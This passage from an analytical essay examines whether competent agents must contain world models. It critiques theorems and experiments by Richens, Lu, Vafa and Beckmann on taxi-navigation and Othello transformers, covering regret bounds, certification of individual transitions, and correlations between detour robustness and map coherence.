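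In a large city, however, nearly all the questions have the same answer. For each turn from each corner, only one of the 4,580 corners is correct, so an agent that always bets "no" has an average regret of about 0.02%. The map recovered from this agent contains no streets, yet its average error is also about 0.02%, which is consistent with the theorem. The bound would reveal much about streets only if the agent's regret were far below 0.02% or the test had a better balance of real and false streets. The paper imposes such a balance in its results for hidden states, but its theorem for visible states weights every possible transition equally.

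Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. Their algorithm gives the agent goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition, repeated n times. For a certified transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

provided the failure rate δ on those goals is below a half. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this gives 0.044, compared with 0.075 from the original theorem. More attempts can't bring it below 0.031, because the second term doesn't depend on n, so after about 250 attempts the original bound is tighter.

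This approach suits agents whose abilities are uneven, so its premise is easier to meet. A taxi agent could earn certificates for the streets of Midtown even if it navigated Harlem very badly. But the premise is also even closer to the conclusion, because the published algorithm takes the transition's probability as an input and issues a certificate only if that value lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. The algorithm therefore helps someone who already knows the environment to check an agent, but it does little to show that competence produces knowledge.

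### Agents that broke the premise

Defenders of the theorem can also cite an experiment in which Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that always failed at some goals. The experiment shows that the recovery procedure can work even when agents don't meet the theorem's worst-case premise.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that competence produces a model, because every agent was designed to plan with one. To choose between n successes in a row and m failures in a row, an agent compared Pⁿ with (1 − P)ᵐ, using its stored estimate of P, the probability of success. The questioning procedure varied the numbers until the agent's choice switched, then calculated P from the switch. Because the choices came directly from the stored estimate, the procedure was almost certain to recover something close to it.

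A better experiment would use agents that learn by trial and error without an explicit model. Richens and colleagues cite several existing agents that can follow new goals written in the theorem's formal language, and suggest applying their map-recovery procedure to these agents. If such an agent did well on long chains of goals but the procedure returned a badly wrong map, that would be close to the counterexample the sceptic needs. An accurate map would be evidence that the theorem's result holds in practice, especially if the agent's training had not included the questions used to recover the map.

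### Do robustness and coherence rise together?

The theorems also gain some support if taxi models that cope better with detours have more coherent maps, as Vafa and colleagues report. The random-walk model copes best with detours and has the most coherent map. Vafa and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that their tests measure something important.

Three models are too few to establish a trend, since two unrelated rankings of them would agree one time in six. The two models trained on efficient routes also performed very similarly, so the comparison is effectively between them and the random-walk model. The training sets differ in size as well as in the type of route, and the network trained on the smallest set has about a seventeenth as many parameters as the other two.

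Beckmann and colleagues report results for five models. Across the five, the correlation between success on the hardest detour test and the compression score is 0.99 (calculated from their table), but nearly all of it comes from the gap between the random-walk models and the efficient-route models. Within each group, the relationship is weak or absent. For example, the small random-walk network does better on detours than the large one but has almost the same compression score. The noisy shortest-path model does slightly better than the shortest-path model on detours and slightly worse on compression.

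The two Othello networks show the same pattern with the same weakness, since the robust and coherent one also had far more training games.

Following one network through training is more informative, because the data and the network's size stay fixed. In the run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, success on detours kept improving as the network got better at locating the taxi, long after its knowledge of legal moves had levelled off. This suggests that robustness depends on tracking the state accurately. But training improves many abilities at once, and these measurements don't isolate knowledge of transitions, which is what the theorems concern.

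One network in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, which learned to predict several future turns jointly, doesn't fit the trend. It handles random detours slightly better than the network trained in the usual way, but its compression score is only about half as high. Beckmann and colleagues did not examine this network. The low score could mean that it loses track of its position on long continuations, as the large random-walk model does, or that its street map is poor. If the map is poor, this network would be the best candidate so far for a robust system without an accurate world model, though it would still have to pass tests with more than one destination at a time.
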